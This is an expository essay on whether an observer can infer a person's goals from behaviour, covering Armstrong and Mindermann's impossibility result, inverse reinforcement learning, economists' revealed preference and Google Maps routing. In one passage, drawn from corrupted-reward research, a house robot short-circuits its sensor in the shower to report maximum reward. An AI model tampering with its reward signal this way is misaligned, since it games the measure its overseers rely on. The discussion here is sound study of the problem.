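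Noisy rationality illustrates this, although it needs a policy that involves chance. Suppose that the woman scores the bakery at 1 and the gym at 0, and picks each road with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the score of the place it leads to and $\beta$ measures how reliably she takes the better option. If $\beta$ is 2.94, she turns left on 95 per cent of mornings. If the bakery's score is −1 and $\beta$ is −2.94, she tends to pick the worse option, but $\beta R$ is the same for each road, so she still turns left on 95 per cent of mornings. On this second account she dislikes the bakery but goes there nearly every day, and she gets what she prefers only on the few mornings when she ends up at the gym. The observer can add any detail to the sensible explanation, such as lapses of attention or a worse record on Mondays, and it will carry over to the second account with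 its sign reversed.

### What a helper stands to lose

Suppose that the friend now wants to act on the woman's behalf, perhaps by driving her somewhere each morning. The driving may change what her choices lead to, so Armstrong and Mindermann let the helper act in a new environment, $M'$, which has the same states and actions but possibly different transition probabilities. If $V_R^{\pi}$ is the value of the helper's policy $\pi$ by the reward function $R$, then the regret is

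$$\text{Reg}(M', \pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

The helper doesn't know $R$, so the proof uses the helper's worst-case regret over all reward functions. It shows that whatever the helper does, this regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

To see why, take the reward function $R$ with the largest gap between the best and the worst that anyone could do. Call the best value $b$ and the worst $w$. The helper's policy earns some value $v$ between them, and loses $b - v$ if the woman's reward function is $R$. If it is $-R$, the best available value is $-w$ and the helper earns $-v$, so the loss is $v - w$. These two losses add up to the whole gap:

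$$(b - v) + (v - w) = b - w.$$

One of them must therefore be at least half the gap. Watching the woman doesn't help avoid this, because everything she does is compatible with both $R$ and $-R$.

Suppose she scores one destination at 1 and the other at −1. A friend who drives to the bakery every day loses nothing if she wants the bakery and 2 points a day if she wants the gym. A friend who tosses a coin loses 1 point a day on average in either case. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee available, and it ignores her behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the best an agent can do is alternate between two states and lose half the attainable value. The theorem there requires only that a large enough set of reward functions be possible, not all of them.

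The half-maximal bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied machines with faulty reward signals. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. A "corruption function" turns the true reward into the reported one, much as a planner turns a reward function into behaviour. They proved that if every corruption function is possible, then every true reward function has a reversed version that would give the same readings through a different fault. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether it is correct and the lower reading for baking cakes is false.

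An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that transferring this theorem to human behaviour had not taken much work, and advised them to emphasise simplicity more. Everitt and colleagues did not find the theorem surprising even in its original setting, because the reported reward has effectively no connection to the true one once every corruption function is allowed. They went on to look for reasonable restrictions on those functions.

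The bound is also a statement about the worst case. A friend who is 95 per cent sure the woman wants bread will do very well on average by driving to the bakery. Such confidence is compatible with the theorem, but it can't have come from her behaviour alone. Suppose the friend starts out regarding $p$ and $-p$ as equally likely, $R$ and $-R$ as equally likely, and the planner as independent of the reward. Every explanation then has a mirror image that has the same initial probability and predicts her behaviour equally well, so $R$ and $-R$ remain equally likely however many mornings the friend watches her.

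A helper who can influence the woman faces a further problem. Suppose she used to go to the gym, until the baker installed a fan that blows the smell of bread across the fork. Her policy includes what she does with the fan on and with it off. She may be rational throughout and want bread whenever she can smell it, or she may want the gym and the fan overrides her. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by regret. An action overrides someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own policy scores badly by that function. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing her reward function, and both explanations fit her behaviour. A baker who assumes that customers are always rational will count every successful manipulation as a service to them. Even knowing the reward function would not remove all danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot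 that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but scientists can still choose among them by preferring simple ones. "No free lunch" theorems show that no method can succeed on every conceivable problem, and computer scientists often get around them in the same way, by treating simple hypotheses as more likely. We might naturally hope that the simplest decomposition of the woman's policy will also be the right one.

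To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object in a given programming language. A list of a million zeros is simple because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly complex, because programs much shorter than the record can print only a tiny fraction of the possible records. The complexity of a decomposition is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

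Take the simplest decomposition that fits the woman's policy, whatever it may be. One instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into the policy. A few more turn the policy into a degenerate decomposition. The programmer can wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and add a reward function of zero. Or the programmer can write a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and add a routine that finds the highest score or the lowest. If $K$ stands for complexity and these conversions never add more than $c$ bits, then

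$$K(\text{degenerate}) \le K(\text{simplest}) + c.$$

They call a language "$c$-reasonable" if it meets this condition, and just "reasonable" if $c$ is intuitively small. Most ordinary programming languages should qualify, since finding the highest score takes little more than a loop and a comparison. Their Proposition 7 is that in a reasonable language, all three degenerate decompositions are among the simplest that fit. Proposition 8 covers the sign flip. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also adds at most $c$ bits, so a sensible decomposition and its opposite have comparable complexity.

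A few dozen bits are negligible next to the length of a program for a person's whole behaviour, but they can matter a lot to an observer who considers simpler explanations more probable. The usual rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so an explanation 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely. The reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission raised the related difficulty that the number of decompositions within the permitted margin grows exponentially with the constant, so being among the simplest means little until somebody shows that the constant is small.

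This is a fair criticism of the word "comparable", but it doesn't give the observer a reliable way to pick the right explanation, because the wrong one won't necessarily need the extra bits. Whether a maximising program is slightly shorter than a minimising one depends on which commands the language happens to provide. An observer who relied on this difference would be using a quirk of the programming language to decide whether the woman loves or hates bread.

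Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help either. One could count running time as well as length, which would count against the greedy decomposition because it has to run the woman's policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent decomposition stays close to the minimum, and that the other two do too if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate decomposition already makes one of them as simple as possible. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three, but a decomposition that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could satisfy this rule.

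### The part without a proof

None of this proves that the right decomposition is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might consist of her actual goals and way of pursuing them. The degenerate decompositions would then be a few bits longer, and choosing the simplest would give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they only conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a reasonable decomposition is not close to the minimum complexity. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They can't define it more exactly, because a formal definition would probably solve the original problem.

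The argument begins with how much detail a reasonable decomposition must contain. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more susceptible. Judging such things feels as easy as holding a conversation, but both are very hard to write down as a program. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail, because they treat every action as equally free of error or equally mistaken.

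This argument has a gap. The policy is complicated too, since it includes everything people do under the influence of anchoring, so a long description of someone's biases might still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Physics also has degenerate explanations, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to its laws. For example, one could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event, and this would be barely longer than the shortest description of those events.

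A more careful version of the argument compares outputs. A reasonable decomposition determines both what the woman does and how far each of her actions falls short of her goals. A program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only her actions, unless a short routine can calculate the shortfalls from the actions. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, the proof assumed that no such routine exists, and a reviewer called this a strong assumption that they had not justified. After reading their reply, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

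People who see the same behaviour disagree about how rational it is, which is some evidence that the routine doesn't exist. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people's answers commonly break a standard rule of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people assess their own values. If two neighbours know everything the woman would ever do and still disagree about whether her pastry habit is a weakness, they must be applying different rules that aren't contained in her behaviour.

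This seems the best of their arguments, though one neighbour may be wrong. They add that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule without finding one. Economists who infer preferences from purchases do have a simple rule, but it assumes that buyers are rational. But failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

Conjecture 9 may therefore be true, but an observer who doubts it still has to deal with the sign flip. The comparison with physics fails here because a physicist mostly uses the laws and the starting conditions together, so two minus signs that cancel inside a theory do no harm. A helper takes the reward function out of the decomposition and pursues it with a different planner, preferably a better one. If the decomposition is the sign-flipped one, the minus sign on the woman's planner no longer cancels the one on the reward function, and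 the helper tries to make her life as bad as possible.

### Changing the terms of the problem

The one-line proof depends on allowing a planner that ignores the reward function. The sign flip needs only the weaker assumption that an observer who considers a planner also considers its opposite. Under that assumption alone, the helper can fall short of the best outcome for the woman by half the gap between her best and worst outcomes. The observer can begin to infer a goal from behaviour if they exclude opposite planners.

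Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who simulated agents walking around a town of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars. The agents varied in whether they planned consistently, whether they foresaw being tempted by a nearby doughnut shop, and whether they knew which places were open. The method inferred the type of agent and some of its preferences reasonably well. However, it chose from only six planners, none of which pursued the opposite of its goal. Even so, some results left open whether the agent's choices were very noisy or it had failed to foresee temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider restricting the planners a fault, since every method has to do it. But the agents' behaviour can't justify the restriction, because the excluded planners would explain that behaviour equally well.

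The simplicity results also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language with a built-in command for ordinary human judgements about motives, which would make the sensible decomposition short, or one in which a greedy planner takes a million lines. These languages would avoid the theorem, but only because their designers had already built in the assumptions the observer was looking for.

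A more promising idea is to watch the woman pursue several goals. Suppose the friend offers her £50 to collect a parcel from the gym, and she turns right. This seems to rule out both a planner that always turns left and one that does the opposite of what she wants, because either would have missed the parcel.

It does so only because the friend assumes she wanted the £50. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, examined what happens without that assumption. They assumed instead that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and found that this isn't enough to identify the goal. If someone chooses perfectly, her behaviour on every task also fits the hypothesis that she is minimising the opposite reward. They also had to assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the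 reward function for some of the tasks.

Known goals show only what the planner does with those particular reward functions. A planner that fits all of this evidence could still do anything with a new reward function, so the observer must also assume that the planner is simple enough for its known behaviour to carry over. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way on different tasks, because people may have habits of thought specific to each. A woman who walks straight to the gym for £50 may still give in to the smell of bread when only her health is at stake. Preferring simpler planners does help somewhat here, because the known goals have already shown whether the planner seeks reward or avoids it. In simulations, Shah and colleagues' attempts to learn the planner from data had mixed results.

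The impossibility result does not cover tasks with known goals. Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's setting as one where the observer learns the reward function and the behavioural model at the same time, from a single stream of data. A known goal adds a second source of information. Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis, where researchers took the server's goal as known, with a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, the researchers then inferred how servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances. Because the researchers did not have to infer the goal from the serves, they could use the serves to learn something about competence.

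Asking people to compare two options, instead of watching them act, runs into the same difficulty. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the choice between options $i$ and $j$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $v_i - v_j$, on how much attention the person pays, $\beta_{ij}$, and on a default leaning towards one of them, $\eta_{ij}$. The logarithm of the odds of choosing $i$ is

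$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j).$$

For any rewards and any amount of attention, some default makes this equation true. If the woman picks a pastry over an apple four times out of five, the left side is about 1.39. She may prefer the pastry by 1.39 points and have no default, or she may prefer the apple by 2 points and have a default of 3.39 towards the pastry, perhaps because the baker puts it at eye level. More comparisons won't separate these explanations, and neither will a larger model or a prior over rewards alone. If we assume that there are no defaults, the option she usually picks must have the higher reward, because attention can't be negative. But the size of the difference remains unknown, because a strong preference with little attention produces the same choices as a weak preference with a lot.

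### The assumptions people share

The woman's neighbours would probably agree that she wants bread. People make such judgements all day and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to any machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share prior beliefs that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Some are about which goals are likely, such as that adults generally want breakfast. Others are about what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue a goal, such as that someone who pays more for chocolate because it tastes better is acting sensibly, while someone who pays more after thinking of a large number has made a mistake.

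This conclusion is partly right, because if behaviour is compatible with every goal, something else must explain why people agree about goals. But the assumption the neighbours share could be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. "Not learned from observation" is true only if observation means watching what people do, since each neighbour also knows from their own experience what it is like to want one thing and do another.

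Looking inside the demonstrator might reveal its goal, but only with assumptions about what its internal states mean. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, who calls a bet at poker either to win money or to charm Bob by losing to him, and imagine that an observer could read the program she runs. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is better than even. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is worse than even. The programs distinguish her two possible motives only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to assume what its states represent.

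They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. In their version, the woman's behaviour corresponds to what is, and her reward function to what ought to be. Connecting the two requires an assumption about her planner, which is how her reward function influences her behaviour.

The comparison suits a friend deciding whether to put up a signpost to the gym, who has to judge which of the woman's actions reflect her aims and which are mistakes. That judgement depends partly on what would be good for her. The comparison suits a psychologist less well. If the woman's goals are facts about her mind, inferring them from behaviour is more like diagnosing an illness from a symptom with several possible causes. A doctor needs a different kind of test for that, not a moral premise. The mathematics is the same in both cases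 because the theorem treats a reward function as a table of scores and does not specify what makes one table hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function, with enough data, would let an observer work out the rest. The most familiar candidate is optimality, the assumption that the woman always takes the best action. This rules out both the anti-greedy planner and the sign flip, but it still permits a reward function that gives her a point for whatever she does.

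## The case for treating the expert as optimal

People who want a machine to learn a task usually look for a demonstrator who is good at it. We don't know whether the woman at the fork is good at getting where she wants to go, but the baker at the end of the left road has run a wood-fired oven for twenty years, and people queue for his bread. Suppose we want a machine to mind the oven at night. Every hour the baker looks at the oven and adds wood, and we want to know what he is trying to achieve.

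The best argument for treating the baker as optimal starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour rules out no goal until the observer assumes something about the planner. An observer who rejects optimality therefore has to assume something else. Optimality at least determines which actions the baker might take for any reward function and environment, without further facts about his psychology. He could fall short of the best action in countless ways, so an observer who assumes error has to choose its kind and strength.

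Choosing an expert also makes the assumption more plausible. To infer a goal, we need the demonstrator to be competent at the goals we want to rule out as well as the one he has, and experts often are. A man who can keep an oven hot could easily keep it cool by leaving it alone, so if the oven is nearly always hot, he probably wants it hot. The woman's case was harder because she might not have been able to walk past the smell of bread.

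### Turning behaviour into inequalities

If we assume the baker is optimal, we can calculate which goals fit his behaviour. Ng and Russell worked out the exact condition a goal must meet in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest case, the goal is a reward function that scores each state, such as a hot oven, whatever the baker does there.

Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts as he does, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for some action $a$, and let $R$ list the score of every state. The value of following the expert's policy is the score now plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

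$$V = R + \gamma P_E V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Now suppose that the expert departs from his policy once, takes action $a$, and then carries on as before. He collects the same score for the present hour either way, so the departure matters only through the state it leads to. It brings no gain if $P_E V$ is at least as large as $P_a V$ in every state. We only need to check single departures. Policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy, keeps making changes of this kind, and as Rawat and Rust explain, it has found the optimum when no change improves the policy. Substituting for $V$, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, also does, gives the condition

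$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

For the baker, let the discount factor be 0.8 per hour, and let these be the chances that the oven is hot an hour later:

| Oven now | He adds wood | He leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 75% | 25% |
| Cool | 50% | 0% |

He always adds wood, so the first column gives $P_E$. Putting the hot state first,

$$(I - 0.8P_E)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.75 & 1.25 \\ 2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

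The top row means that if the oven is hot now, he can expect 3.75 discounted hours of a hot oven and 1.25 of a cool one. Adding wood raises the chance of a hot oven by 0.5 in either state, so both rows of $P_E - P_a$ are $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the condition becomes

$$0.625\,(R_{\text{hot}} - R_{\text{cool}}) \ge 0.$$

The baker therefore likes a hot oven at least as much as a cool one. That is easy to guess without matrices, but the same calculation works for problems too large to guess at. Each alternative action gives one inequality per state, and these inequalities are all linear in $R$, so a computer can solve them by linear programming.

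Scoring only states also excludes the reward function that awards the baker a point for whatever he does, since that function has to score actions. But then the reward function can't account for how tiring it is to carry wood. We would be assuming, before watching the baker, that he doesn't mind the work, which is a question about his goals.

### Several goals for one optimal baker

Even if the baker is optimal, many reward functions fit the baker's behaviour. The one that gives zero to everything fits, and any other that fits will also fit if we double all its scores.

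Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove part of this ambiguity by requiring that no score be negative and that all the scores add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. For a single optimal demonstrator, the remaining reward functions form the feasible reward set, which is a polytope, a flat-faced solid in a space with one dimension for each score. But the set still includes the reward function that gives every state and action the same score, which explains as little as the zero reward.

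Scoring actions as well as states creates a more troublesome ambiguity. Suppose an hour with a hot oven is worth $x$ points more to the baker than an hour with a cool one, and he loses $c$ points each time he adds wood. From the matrix above, starting with a hot oven is worth $1.25x$ more in the long run than starting with a cool one. Adding wood raises the chance that the oven will be hot in an hour by 0.5, so it gains him $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1.25x = 0.5x$. He should add wood if $x$ is at least $2c$.

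Let the true values be $x = 3.2$ and $c = 1$. The table compares his reward function with another that fits his behaviour equally well:

| Situation | Wants a hot oven, dislikes the work | Likes adding wood, doesn't care about heat |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, adds wood | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Hot, leaves it | 3.2 | 0 |
| Cool, adds wood | −1 | 0.6 |
| Cool, leaves it | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column comes from the left by potential-based shaping. We choose any number $h(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward function $r$ with

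$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s),$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here the potential is 4 for a hot oven and 0 for a cool one. The baker receives the potential of the next state in advance, discounted by an hour, and pays it back when he gets there. These amounts cancel over time, except for the potential of the state he starts in, which he can't change. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy as it was.

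This also means that the ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for noisily rational demonstrators, any reward function that fits the behaviour gives the correct difference in value between two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A machine choosing between two routines for the same oven could therefore use either column. It could even use the logarithm of the probability that the baker takes each action as the reward, although that only describes his behaviour.

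But if we want to understand the baker, or to predict what he will do with a different oven, we have to choose between the columns. Economists often do this by fixing the score of one action in every state, typically setting doing nothing to zero. For the baker, this convention selects the right-hand column, which is wrong because doing nothing beside a hot oven is worth 3.2 points to him. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with a false assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when conditions change.

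### Giving the baker worse wood

The two explanations of the baker predict different behaviour when the wood is wet. Suppose a wet log raises the chance of a hot oven by only 25 percentage points, while leaving the oven has the same effect as before. If he adds wood only to heat the oven, he now gains $0.25x$, or 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point of effort. A man who simply likes adding wood would keep adding it. If the baker stops, we can discard the right-hand column.

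In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide the ambiguity in inferring a goal from behaviour into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because the same preferences can be written in different ways, for instance by doubling every score. They consider it superficial because it makes no difference in any environment. Experimental ambiguity comes from having seen the expert in too few environments, and an observer can reduce it by placing the expert in others.

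The baker's choices about wood can quickly narrow the range for $x$. If a log raises the chance of a hot oven by $\delta$, the baker gains $\delta x$ by adding it, so he adds it only if $x$ is at least $c/\delta$. He adds dry wood and refuses wet wood, which puts $x$ between $2c$ and $4c$. His choice about a batch that raises the chance by a third would show whether $x$ is above or below $3c$. We can keep halving the range this way, and ten such batches would narrow it to about $0.002c$.

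Amin and Singh prove a similar result for an observer who can watch the expert in any environment. The observer can identify a reward function on $d$ states to within an error of $\epsilon$ using a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. In a simple maze, their approach did much better than methods that used a single environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work inferred rewards from one fixed environment and aimed to imitate the expert there. They make the same criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person can actively help the machine learn the goal, because much of the ambiguity remains if the person and the machine share only one task.

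An expert who is only noisily rational can reveal more about his goal than a perfect one. Suppose a baker sometimes fails to add wood to his oven when he should. How often he makes this mistake can tell us how much better adding wood is, which we couldn't learn if he always chose correctly. In the noisily rational model, the log odds that he adds wood are proportional to the difference in value between adding it and leaving it, so if we know how noisy his choices are, we can calculate that difference from his odds.

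Even so, one environment isn't enough to recover the baker's scores. There are four, one for each row of the table, but we observe only two frequencies in his behaviour, one for a hot oven and one for a cool one. We are missing the potential of each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover it by watching an expert with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Dry and wet wood differ enough to determine all four scores, up to a constant added to every one, which no experiment could reveal.

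Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has a list of possible environments and wants to use as little of the expert's time as possible. This is a realistic problem in robotics, where a laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their method tries the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function, then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain and matter for the other environments.

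After $n$ rounds of demonstrations, the loss from using the inferred reward function in any listed environment provably shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward function.

These advances identify the reward function only after the observer has assumed a particular planner. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from noise of a known strength, and that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features. Extra environments can't replace these assumptions, because the sign flip works in each environment separately. A baker with the opposite goals who always takes the worst action for them would make the same choice as the original baker with every batch of wood.

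The experiments also wouldn't correct a mistake about the baker's patience. After many batches, the observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 will conclude that $x$ is $3.2c$. But a baker with a discount factor of 0.5 would make the same choices if heat were worth $5.6c$ to him, so the observer's estimate may be very precise but wrong.

### Why economists assume that people maximise

Economists have relied on a similar assumption for much longer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on consumers' choices, an approach that became known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys bread when she could have afforded rice, we infer that she prefers bread. If she later buys rice when she could have afforded bread, the two choices conflict, unless she is indifferent or her tastes have changed.

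Behaviour in a single environment may not be able to contradict the assumption of maximisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy which gives every action some chance fits the noisy form of the assumption perfectly. Behaviour across several environments can contradict it. If the baker added the driest wood and the wettest but refused wood in between, the only values of $x$ and $c$ that would fit are zero for both. We would have to say that he cared about neither heat nor work, or give up the idea that he was maximising a fixed reward.

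Dynamic discrete choice extends revealed preference to decisions with later consequences. In John Rust's 1987 study, a maintenance manager at a bus company in Wisconsin decided each month whether to replace a bus engine or keep running it. Replacement is expensive now, while an old engine costs more to maintain and may break down. Rust assumed the manager was minimising these costs over time, and used the mileage of each engine at replacement to estimate how the manager weighed them against each other.

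A strictly optimal manager would always make the same decision at the same mileage, and real managers don't. Economists usually explain this by supposing that he can see things they can't, such as an odd noise from the engine or a free afternoon in the workshop. They add an unobserved amount $\varepsilon(a)$ to the value of each action, and he takes the action with the highest total. If these amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the chance that he takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

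$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action as far as the economist can see, and $\sigma$ measures how much the unobserved amounts vary.

This is the formula for noisy rationality, but it has a different meaning here. Rawat and Rust explain that the randomness in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method represents mistakes in choosing. In the economists' model, the manager never makes a mistake. If the woman at the fork turns right one day, an observer using the Bayesian method would say she made a mistake, while an observer using the economists' model would say she had a reason to turn right. How often she turns each way isn't enough to tell which observer is right, but a friend who wanted to help her would need to know.

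Economists accept such a strong assumption mainly because they want to predict what people will do under conditions nobody has observed, such as a lower car tax in Denmark. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of people's preferences and beliefs are better for this than summaries of past behaviour, since people change their behaviour when policy changes. To predict the change, economists need something that stays the same. They assume people will keep their preferences and go on maximising, so a new policy alters only the conditions in which they choose.

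A similar idea has worked in simulated robotics. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" after training. An imitation method that had learned to match an expert's movement failed completely, but a method that recovered a reward function allowed the ant to learn a new way of crawling. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic results and rewards depend only on states, so the experiment is encouraging but not conclusive.

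Economic applications seldom meet those conditions, but sometimes researchers can plausibly fix the value of one choice in advance. Lee and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust survey, studied people who pay to read serial fiction one episode at a time. The researchers set the value of quitting to zero, which is reasonable because a reader who quits gets nothing further from the story. They then estimated what readers wanted and simulated different prices. In the simulations, making weak episodes free and charging for the most gripping ones kept people reading and raised revenue.

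### Routes in Google Maps

Google Maps' route recommendation system is probably the most impressive evidence that assuming competence is useful. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues fitted its 360 million parameters to a two-week sample of trips. They report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality, but this does not measure how satisfied travellers were.

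Barnes and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the traveller's route exactly. They compared their method with a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Travellers | Exact matches, older system | Exact matches, inferred reward function | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 15.9% |
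| Two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24.1% |

The improvement is relative to the older system, so the absolute gain for drivers is almost seven percentage points. The abstract describes the whole range as global, but worldwide data existed only for driving. Many of the routes that don't match exactly are close. The average overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose from 69 to 72 per cent.

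The experiment also offers some support for strict optimality. In the nine test areas, Barnes and colleagues compared methods that model the driver differently. When the reward function scored every road segment separately, a method whose planner always takes the best route matched 48.5 per cent of driving routes. Their own method, which allows for noise over the next few road segments and then follows the best route, matched 49.3 per cent. Scoring every segment separately made a much larger difference, since the strict method matched only 42.4 per cent with a simple reward function.

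Route data suit this kind of inference well because each destination creates a slightly different environment. A driver going to the station and another going to the airport may care about the same things, such as time, hills and safety, but they must trade these off on different roads. Ordinary trips therefore provide the variety that Villin and colleagues want to create by experiment.

But the system is also given the destination of every trip, which the woman's friend doesn't know, so the reward function only has to account for the choice of road. If the woman turns left, the system can learn whether she prefers the quiet street to the main road, but not that she meant to go to the gym.

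Some of the learned scores don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned to give it a large positive score. This corrected the recommendation, but the score made up for an error in the map rather than reflecting a preference for gated roads.

Barnes and colleagues used trips by people who had navigation switched on. Some of these people were presumably following the app's advice, so their routes would reflect what Google had already recommended as well as what they wanted. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This is sensible if such trips are mistakes, but it means they had partly decided what competent driving looks like before the inference began. They acknowledge that, despite this filtering, the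 system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

Someone who wants a route like the ones other people take will still get a better recommendation from the system than from its predecessor. But Barnes and colleagues would need evidence other than agreement with those routes to show that the recommendations serve travellers' goals. If most people in a town take a slow road to work, they may like the view, or they may never have noticed the faster road behind the station. Either way, the system will learn to recommend the slow road, and its measured route quality will go up.

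## The case for assuming less than optimality

A driver who has never noticed the faster road behind the station still gives us evidence about where he wants to go. An observer who allows for mistakes doesn't have to conclude that he likes slow roads. Researchers have tried several ways of allowing for mistakes, but each still requires the observer to know something about the demonstrator before the behaviour counts as evidence of a goal.

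### Noisy rationality in numbers

Suppose the woman at the fork turns left, towards the bakery, on 73 per cent of mornings and right on the others. An observer who assumes optimality has to conclude that she values the two roads exactly equally. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can draw the more natural conclusion that she prefers the bakery and sometimes makes a mistake.

Let $\Delta$ be the bakery's score minus the gym's, and let $\beta$ again be her reliability, usually called the rationality parameter. If the consequences are immediate, noisy rationality gives

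$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

Her behaviour determines only the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$, so all of these accounts fit it equally well:

| $\beta$ | $\Delta$ | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers the bakery by a point and is fairly careless |
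| 2 | 0.5 | She prefers the bakery by half a point and takes more care |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers the gym by a point and tends to take the worse road |

Watching her for longer gives a more precise estimate of the product, but it doesn't rule out any row of the table. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the product runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 after 100 mornings, and from 0.95 to 1.04 after 27 years.

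The bottom row is the sign flip, and the observer can exclude it by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. This is far weaker than assuming optimality, because it only requires her to take the better road more often than the wrong one. She could take the wrong road on 49 mornings out of 100. With this assumption, the observer can infer that she prefers the bakery, but not how strongly.

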